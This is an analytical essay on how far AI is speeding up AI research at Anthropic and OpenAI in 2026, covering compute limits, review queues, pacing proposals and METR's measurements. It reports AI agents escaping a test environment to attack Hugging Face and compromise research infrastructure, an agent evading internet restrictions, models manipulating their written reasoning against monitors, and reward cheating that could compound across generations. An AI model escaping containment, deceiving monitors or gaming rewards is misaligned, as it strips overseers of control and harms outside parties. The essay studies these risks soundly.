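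Stopping bad runs early may be easier. If half of all runs fail and an agent stops each of these after a quarter of its planned length, the average run uses 62.5 percent as much compute, so the same chips can support 1.6 times as many runs. But the agent might stop a method that would have overtaken the others later, as some optimisers do.

Agents have their best record in making code faster, but the possible gain is limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be 37 percent faster if every experiment ran twice as fast. Companies' main training programs probably leave much less room for improvement than the code in Anthropic's speed test.

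Part of the gain may also disappear as models grow. Faster code reduces the compute needed for the main training run too, and a company will probably use the freed compute to train a larger model. Its near-frontier experiments then grow as well. Whitfill and Wu note that when a better algorithm improves the efficiency of experiments and main runs equally, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same.

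Running AI agents also takes chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but outsiders don't know how large it is now. If agents use a tenth of the chips that experiments had been using, labour has to grow by about 10 percent to compensate under either formula. If they use half, labour has to grow by a factor of 1.8 under Greenblatt's formula and 5.5 under the stricter one.

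## Human review and safety restrictions as limits on speed

Agents also create work for the people who check their output. A colleague reads the researcher's attention code before it is added to the shared codebase, because a mistake like the overlooked layer could also spoil other teams' experiments. This review takes a person's time, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

### The review queue

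Suppose a company's engineers submit 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 125. With agents, submissions rise eightfold to 800, while better tools only double the reviewers' capacity, to 250. The company can now merge 250 checked changes a week, 2.5 times as many as before, and the other 550 join a queue. After four weeks, 2,200 changes are waiting, almost nine weeks of work for the reviewers. If a changes arrive each week and reviewers can check c of them, a change submitted after t weeks has to wait

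t × (a/c − 1)

weeks. Here every week of work adds 2.2 weeks to the wait. Meanwhile the rest of the code keeps changing, so some of the queued changes will no longer fit when their turn comes.

Delays start well before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and take a random time to check, a change takes 1/(c − a) weeks on average from submission to approval. With the original capacity of c = 125 changes a week, the average is a fifth of a working day at a = 100 submissions a week, one working day at 120 and a full week at 124. A 24 percent rise in submissions, from 100 to 124, therefore makes the average change take 25 times as long.

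Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck and a sign of Amdahl's law in its own organisation, but gives no figures for the delay. It has the same difficulty outside engineering, where staff working with AI now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

A company in this position can limit its agents' output, spend less than a third of the usual time reviewing each change, or merge some changes that nobody has read. The last option is risky. If 5 percent of changes contain a serious bug and a reviewer finds 80 percent of those, one serious bug a week got through before the company had agents. If reviewers now check 250 changes a week and the other 550 are merged unread, 30 serious bugs get through each week.

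### AI checking AI

Anthropic now has a Claude model review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Those bugs had already got past the engineers who wrote and checked the code, so the reviewer probably finds more than a third of ordinary bugs. But the test doesn't show how often it raises false alarms, and a warning prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it. In the example, a reviewer that caught a third of the remaining bugs would reduce the number getting through from 30 a week to 20, which is still far more than the one a week that got through before.

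To stop the queue from growing, the automated reviewer would have to approve 550 of the 800 weekly changes, or 69 percent, without a person reading them. That is reasonably safe only if the reviewer and the model that wrote the code make different mistakes, but related models may make the same ones. A reviewer that looks only at the lines an agent changed will also miss an attention layer that the agent forgot to change. A company can measure how often the reviewer misses bugs by planting known ones and having people read a random sample of approved changes. It also has to make sure somebody still understands the code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

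Companies also have to check agents' actions, such as deleting files or connecting to other machines, as they work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they oversee their agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figures. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

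If a person needed an hour for each flagged transcript, reading them all would take 2,500 full-time staff, whereas reading 50 takes little more than one person's working week. This human review hardly slows research, because it happens afterwards and covers so few transcripts, but it depends on software to rank them correctly. If just one flagged transcript in 1,000 contained something serious, there would be 100 of them a week, and reviewers would miss at least half even if the ranking were perfect. The low rate of blocked actions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the system let through.

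Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Pachocki warns that this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete multi-step tasks without writing any. A company that no longer trusts its monitors has to give agents less freedom or have people check more of their work, and both take time.

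### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI had to restrict its research several times in 2026. In July, a large group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It soon restored the service with much stricter limits, but the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

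On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further limits, and the model could now run only in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by another 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI published only the percentages, but together they imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total:

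| Model class | Share before 7 August | A week later, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total compute therefore fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls and will move to other uses. Its researchers also reported finding other work for the chips.

Research may have slowed by more than 2 percent, because the company would probably have given the other experiments the chips in the first place if they had been just as useful. If an hour of compute on other models contributes half as much to progress as an hour on Astra, the total value of the compute in the table falls by 14 percent.

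The 59.2 percent figure also has an unusual baseline. Most of the Astra compute in this category between 20 July and 6 August went to test runs for the new safety and security measures, so some of the decline may reflect the end of those tests. Other models may have been recovering from the July shutdown anyway. One week of data isn't enough to separate these causes from a deliberate shift.

In July the restrictions affected the service that training depended on, so there was little other reinforcement learning for the chips to do, and compute fell. In August they affected one class of models, and most of the work moved elsewhere. A narrow restriction can contain a dangerous model without slowing the company much, which is useful if the aim is containment but not if it is to slow AI development as a whole.

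A broader pause followed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. The pause on training and evaluation lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Research on these models largely stopped during that time, but staff could still analyse old results and work with weaker models. The delay to the next model may therefore have been shorter than the pause, unless the new safeguards kept slowing the work.

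### Faults passed on to the next model

Safety checks may matter more as models do more of the work on their successors. A current model might write the next model's training tasks, grade its answers and look for problems in its behaviour. If the current model tends to cheat, it could build tasks that reward cheating and fail to report the result. The next model would then cheat more often and help train and check the one after it.

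Whether such a fault grows depends on how much of it people and software remove in each generation. Let k be the factor by which a fault would increase from one model to the next without any checks, and c the share of it that the checks remove. The fault then changes by a factor of

k × (1 − c)

per generation. If k is 3 and the checks remove 80 percent, the factor is 0.6, and less than 5 percent of the original fault remains after six generations. If the checks remove only 50 percent, the factor is 1.5, and the fault is 11 times as common after six generations. These numbers are invented, but they show why a gradual decline in the quality of checking could matter so much. With k at 3, the fault begins to grow as soon as the checks catch less than two thirds of it.

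Anthropic suggests that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood over successive generations, until people lose control. It offers no experiment that follows a fault through several generations. It also suggests that models might instead be aligned well enough, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, to find safety methods that people have missed, or to halt development if they can't find any.

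The evidence for the separate steps is better. Experiments have shown that a model can pass on hidden traits through the data it writes, although mainly to models with the same origin. Weak checking has also occurred in practice: older models that tested Anthropic's faulty computer tasks missed loopholes that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. However, the loopholes were flaws in the tasks, and the older models hadn't caused them by cheating.

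In Anthropic's coding environments, however, Mythos 5.1 cheated to earn rewards less often than earlier models did, so faults don't inevitably accumulate. But another Claude model counted the instances of cheating, and if models become worse at recognising a fault they share, such a count would fall even as the fault spread. Comparing the count with one made by people or an unrelated model would help rule this out.

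### A waiting period for new models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Current models can be studied for these problems, so he believes an extra year or two would be worth a great deal.

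In November, Amodei proposed a specific limit. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After developing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei chose a waiting period because companies have long used AI for harmless tasks such as making chips work more efficiently, and the law has to draw a line somewhere between those tasks and a model that builds its successor alone.

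Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Research on safety and security is exempt, as Michael Parekh notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The length makes a large difference. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one can help with the next only after the wait, the effects are:

| Wait | Share of the 120 days in which the new model can help | Maximum number of generations per year that can each help build the next |
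|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 6 |
| 90 days | 25% | 4 |

Research continues with the previous model during the wait, so a 60-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 60 days. But the same wait limits research more as development speeds up. If models came every 60 days, a 60-day wait would prevent each one from helping with its immediate successor.

The rule would be hard to enforce. A company might avoid it by training a series of models, none of them significantly better than the last. It might also call a project safety research even though the result, such as a better way to find faulty training tasks, improves capabilities too. And people could spend the waiting period preparing experiments for the new model to run on the first day it is allowed.

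Häggström, who wants companies to stop unilaterally, considers the 14 days inadequate and criticises Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do the same. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations, waiting 14 days per model would gain the world 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. By the same calculation, waiting 60 to 90 days per model would gain 360 to 540 days.

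In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay freed more employees for safety work, and the company repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. It is hard to judge from this count how serious the weaknesses were. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

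David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A large company can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a new competitor can, and an agency with the power to delay models might come to depend on the established companies for expertise. However, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and delaying much stronger models would restrict Anthropic itself whenever it led.

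Sacks had made a different objection in September. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that he told Amodei to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" and to stop pretending that the companies needed anyone's permission. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can slow down without a law. But it is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants for everyone, and a company that waits alone risks losing its position to one that doesn't. Companies may not be able to solve this by agreeing among themselves, since some forms of coordination would, according to Amodei, be legally difficult without the government's support. A national law would bind all American companies but not their Chinese competitors, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

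## How much faster AI development has become

Amodei's case for a waiting period rests on his claim that AI now advances much faster because it helps build the next models. Companies publish many figures about this work, but most describe what staff and agents do, not how fast the models improve.

### Measures of activity

The broadest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of all the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude models did most of the rating and may have overstated Claude's share. But the same bias would probably have raised the February figure too, so most of the increase is likely to be real.

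The increase can still exaggerate the change in people's work, because a task counts only once it crosses a threshold. Suppose that 25 of every 100 tasks needed two small corrections from a person in February and only a final approval in August. The share that Claude leads would rise from 1 to 26 percent, although each of those tasks might take the person only a few minutes less. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets. If the 26 percent took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would be 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In practice the led tasks take some human time and AI helps with many of the others, so the gain could be smaller or larger.

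In Anthropic's March poll, the median estimate was that people produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average estimate was about 12 times with the company's most capable internal model. That figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat program, where staff voted with emoji.

People can mean very different things by an answer of "4 times". On Redwood Research's strict reading, it means that AI is as valuable to the company as having every employee get four hours of work done in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who now makes four times as many charts might honestly answer 4, yet she might accept losing her AI agents if she could get two hours of work done in each hour.

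METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys, though its detailed objections concern an earlier one used in Anthropic's February risk report. In its review of that report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options, which would help with the other problems but not with people's poor sense of their own speed. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

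OpenAI publishes more about usage, but its ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday is an average, which can hide large differences between people. If one researcher in ten runs 22 agent-days of work a day and the other nine run one each, the average is also 3.1. Spending on agents is very uneven. Kahn reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in August, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI.

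If OpenAI counted both figures the same way, median spending quadrupled in about two months. Some of that rise may come from newer models that cost more per token, and some from agents that work longer on each request. Spending also includes the full cost of failed attempts. The rise does show that researchers find agents useful enough to keep using more of them, although researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to limit their use.

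The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, is closer to actual research. But a lucky rerun counts as much as a discovery, and the number rises when people split one large experiment into five small ones. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to fall short of these metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks. It also says the figures match many employees' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

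### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models themselves are improving requires comparing them over time, including those a company hasn't released. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

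METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this view. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

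Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose where a cut affected its conclusions, and the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

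The missing evidence might not have settled the question anyway. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

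METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely to have been looking for a large number.

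### From test scores to a rate

The main public evidence is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks because a test that was hard in 2024 is often too easy in 2026. Epoch AI's index deals with this by estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. In a simple form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise as ability grows. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place an early model and a late one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark.

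METR used Anthropic's version of this index, called AECI. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points per month after October 2025 / points per month before.

The result was a ratio of 1.9, meaning Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in almost two. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the benchmarks. When METR varied its analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

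Much of this range comes from assumptions about how difficult the test questions are, which matter most for models that answer nearly everything correctly. In the formula above, a rise from 95 to 98 percent represents almost as much ability as a rise from 50 to 73 percent. A percentage point gained by luck adds 0.04 units of measured ability at 50 percent and 0.42 units at 97 percent. Solving the last few questions shows a large gain in ability if they are much harder than the rest, but very little if they are only slightly harder or their answer keys contain mistakes. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with scores near the maximum, so these assumptions affect the recent models most and can change the later rate without changing the earlier one.

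Even models in the middle of the scale have uncertain scores. On its own index, Epoch AI gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and the October 2024 version a score of 134.3, with an interval of 129.9 to 138.7 for the second score. Progress between the two could have been anywhere from nothing to 26 points a year. Fitting a trend line to more models reduces the error, but a company releases only a few important models a year, so the unreleased models that METR could include were valuable.

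### Choices that change the ratio

The measured speedup depends heavily on which periods are compared. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's best model scores 100 in March 2024, 109 in October 2024, 114 in March 2025, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The gain in the last year is 2.3 times the gain from October 2024 to October 2025, but about 1.6 times the gain from March 2024 to March 2025. This example subtracts endpoints, whereas METR fitted lines to the scores of many models.

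| Earlier period | Later period | Points per month before | Points per month after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.9 |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 | 0.83 | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| March 2024 to March 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.3 |
| March to October 2024 | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.29 | 1.92 | 1.5 |

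The company's progress is the same in every row, but the ratio is high when the earlier period contains mostly slow months. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, which had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Someone who takes 2024 as the normal pace would therefore see less acceleration than someone who compares this year with last year.

The ratio also depends on how the models are dated. METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, because public releases can come months later. If the company in the example had released its last model three months after finishing it, an outsider would see 23 points of progress in 15 months instead of 12, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

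A ratio of 1.9 can also come from a single jump. If the example company had kept gaining one point a month but gained an extra 11 points in April 2026, its total for the year would still be 23, but the next year it would gain only 12 again. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, was a jump of this kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have come from an unusually large model, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz considers a one-time jump defensible based on the public models alone, but not once the unreleased ones are included. METR likewise found that the newest internal models made a lasting change more plausible. It also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and unlike outside analysts, it had seen Anthropic's compute data.

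The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic might tune its models more to its internal tests, which would raise its index scores above what an independent tester would find. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour the smaller ratio, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so that a shared scale understates its recent progress.

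These explanations lead to quite different conclusions, and the published data aren't enough to choose between them. The index alone is good evidence that progress sped up, since even METR's least favourable analysis gave a ratio above 1, but it is weak evidence that the ratio is close to 2. METR's estimate of about 2 also depends on the evidence Anthropic removed.

Estimates had been rising for weeks before METR published. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for its Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Including the recent internal models then raised the estimate to 1.9. The later period is still short and each new model extends it, so the estimate could change considerably in either direction.

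### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. First, overall capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

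In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers given there, METR worked out that one indicator Anthropic tracks corresponded to progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

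METR has the stronger argument. The estimate of 1.97 is uncertain by several tenths, so the true value is almost as likely to be 2.1 as 1.8, and readers of the public sentence would not have guessed that Anthropic was so close to its own threshold. Still, the public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic reported growing uncertainty about the risks, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted at the time.

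METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to come well before serious danger. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

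Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence, concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's stock market filing says only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy's wording is compatible with both views. METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. In the invented example, the company is 1.9 times as fast as its average but only 1.5 times as fast as in its best seven months. Whether seven months counts as sustained and when AI began to contribute much are both matters of interpretation.

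### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. Others said AI lets people try many more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement.

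If the company is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's contribution it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). Since this is less than 2, METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can both be correct if Anthropic's statement refers only to the effect of AI. However, agents already gave some help before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a somewhat higher number.

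AI mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff reported early "signs of life".

Cotra estimates how much faster AI would have to make people work to double overall progress by itself. If software provides two thirds of the progress and larger training runs provide the rest, software has to advance 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If software provides half, it has to advance 3 times as fast. Cotra rounds this to a range of 2 to 3. If labour and research compute matter equally for software progress, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she raises the estimate to about 10.

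She finds it striking that this is close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support, because METR treats the emoji polls as very loose evidence. An uplift of 10 would also be a surprising increase from Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the spring.

If research compute also grew, less uplift would be needed to explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If staff become four times as productive, he argues, the company will do best by also quadrupling its research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments.

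Under Greenblatt's formula, the increases in labour and research compute together make software progress 4 times as fast, which is two doublings. Labour accounts for 55 percent of those doublings and compute for 45 percent. If labour and compute together account for 80 percent of the whole acceleration, AI's share, which comes through labour, is 55 percent of that 80 percent, or 44 percent. Compute's share is 36 percent, and other causes account for the remaining 20 percent.

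The split changes if the company adds less compute. The table assumes that AI makes labour four times as productive in every case:

| Research compute | Software progress | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 71% | 57% |
| 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 81% | 65% |
| Unchanged | 2.1 times | 100% | 80% |

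Each extra unit of compute may well cost more than the last, because the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. Tadepalli concedes this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model. He calculates that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if each doubling of compute raises the cost of the next unit about 2.5 times. This corresponds to the third row, where AI gets 81 percent of the joint gain under the formula. AI would then account for 80 percent of the whole acceleration only if nothing else contributed.

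A company might also be slow to reallocate its chips. To get to the same 80 percent, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if companies paid so little attention to how they allocate compute. Some of METR's interviews support him, including one with a researcher who described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

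Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but he has no figures for what it did. Research compute was already growing fast before the acceleration, and Kwa estimates that it triples every year. That growth helped keep progress steady while good ideas became harder to find, so only growth above the old trend can explain a faster pace. If Anthropic's research compute tripled in both years, it explains none of the acceleration, however large the total has become. Anthropic now publishes how it allocates its compute, but figures for more than one date are needed to tell whether its research compute has been growing faster than before.

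The dispute is partly about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster work nor the extra chips. METR's 80 percent could then be correct even if Tadepalli is right about the compute. With his split, Tadepalli instead estimates how much of the acceleration would remain if someone held research compute to its old trend. That is more useful to a government considering limits on research compute, and he argues that the result favours such limits.

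The answer also affects estimates of how much more productive AI has made people. If research compute grows in step with labour, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires a labour uplift of only 2.5, compared with Cotra's 10. METR's result is therefore compatible with very different uplifts, and working out the actual one from the pace of progress requires knowing how much research compute has grown.

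### OpenAI's index and the public models

OpenAI tracks its own version of Epoch AI's index. Its November report lists the index as an output of research, along with experiments and lines of code, and treats agent usage as an input. This separation is sensible because more usage helps only if the outputs improve. But OpenAI's index has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's because the company computes it itself. The two companies' growth rates are comparable only if their benchmarks and starting dates match, and neither rate by itself shows what caused the growth.

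Some measures of progress use only public models, not developers' internal data. One is METR's time horizon, which now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When METR first published this trend in March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months for the whole period since 2019, but only about four months for 2024 and 2025. The current pace is therefore 1.9 times the long-run pace but only 1.1 times the more recent one. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed many of its tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their latest update that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

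To test whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, Epoch AI fits several kinds of curve to the same scores. One is a straight line, which means no acceleration. Another can bend once, at a date found by the fitting program rather than chosen by hand, but only if the bend improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A third uses separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Others bend upwards gradually.

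The separate lines matter because developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025, during the period METR uses as its baseline for Anthropic. A new training method can raise scores suddenly or speed up their growth for a while, whether or not agents helped develop it. If the acceleration since October 2025 comes from AI's help with research in general, it should outlast any one method and appear at other companies whose agents do similar work. METR found a ratio of 1.4 when it included all developers' models, which is a first, imprecise indication that progress outside Anthropic has accelerated less, or that the benchmarks make it look that way.

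## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps to build them. This could be a one-time gain, after which the pace levels off or falls. It could also be the start of a loop in which better models speed up research, faster research produces still better models, and each round takes less time than the last. Good's 1965 argument depends on such a loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that self-improvement could matter a great deal and still fall short of explosive growth.

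Large gains alone don't show that the loop is accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily mean the next will take less time. If one model gains 10 index points in four months and its successor gains 12 in six, the second gain is larger, but the pace has fallen from 2.5 points a month to 2.

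### The growth model

Economists usually describe the loop with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies. Applied to AI, A is the level of software, and doubling A means that a company needs half as much computing power for the same result. Then

growth rate of A = c × effort^λ / A^β.

Effort is the amount of research, and c is a constant. The return to research effort, λ, is normally below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doubling the effort makes A grow 1.52 times as fast, but after each doubling of A, the same effort produces 71 percent as much growth as before.

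Suppose a company doubles its research effort by hiring people, then hires no more. Growth in software, A, jumps by 52 percent, then slows as ideas get harder to find. By the time A has doubled 1.2 times, growth is back at its old rate. The number of times software doubles before the boost from one doubling of research effort is gone, here 1.2, equals λ/β and is usually called r.

The loop closes when AI does the research. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to A and

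growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means r exceeds 1. The table shows three invented cases in which the first doubling of A takes six months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months.

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 45 months |
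| Ideas get harder quickly | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 100 months |
| Ideas get harder slowly, but compute for experiments is fixed | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 108 months |

The last case uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. If only labour grows, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, and the loop slows down instead of accelerating.

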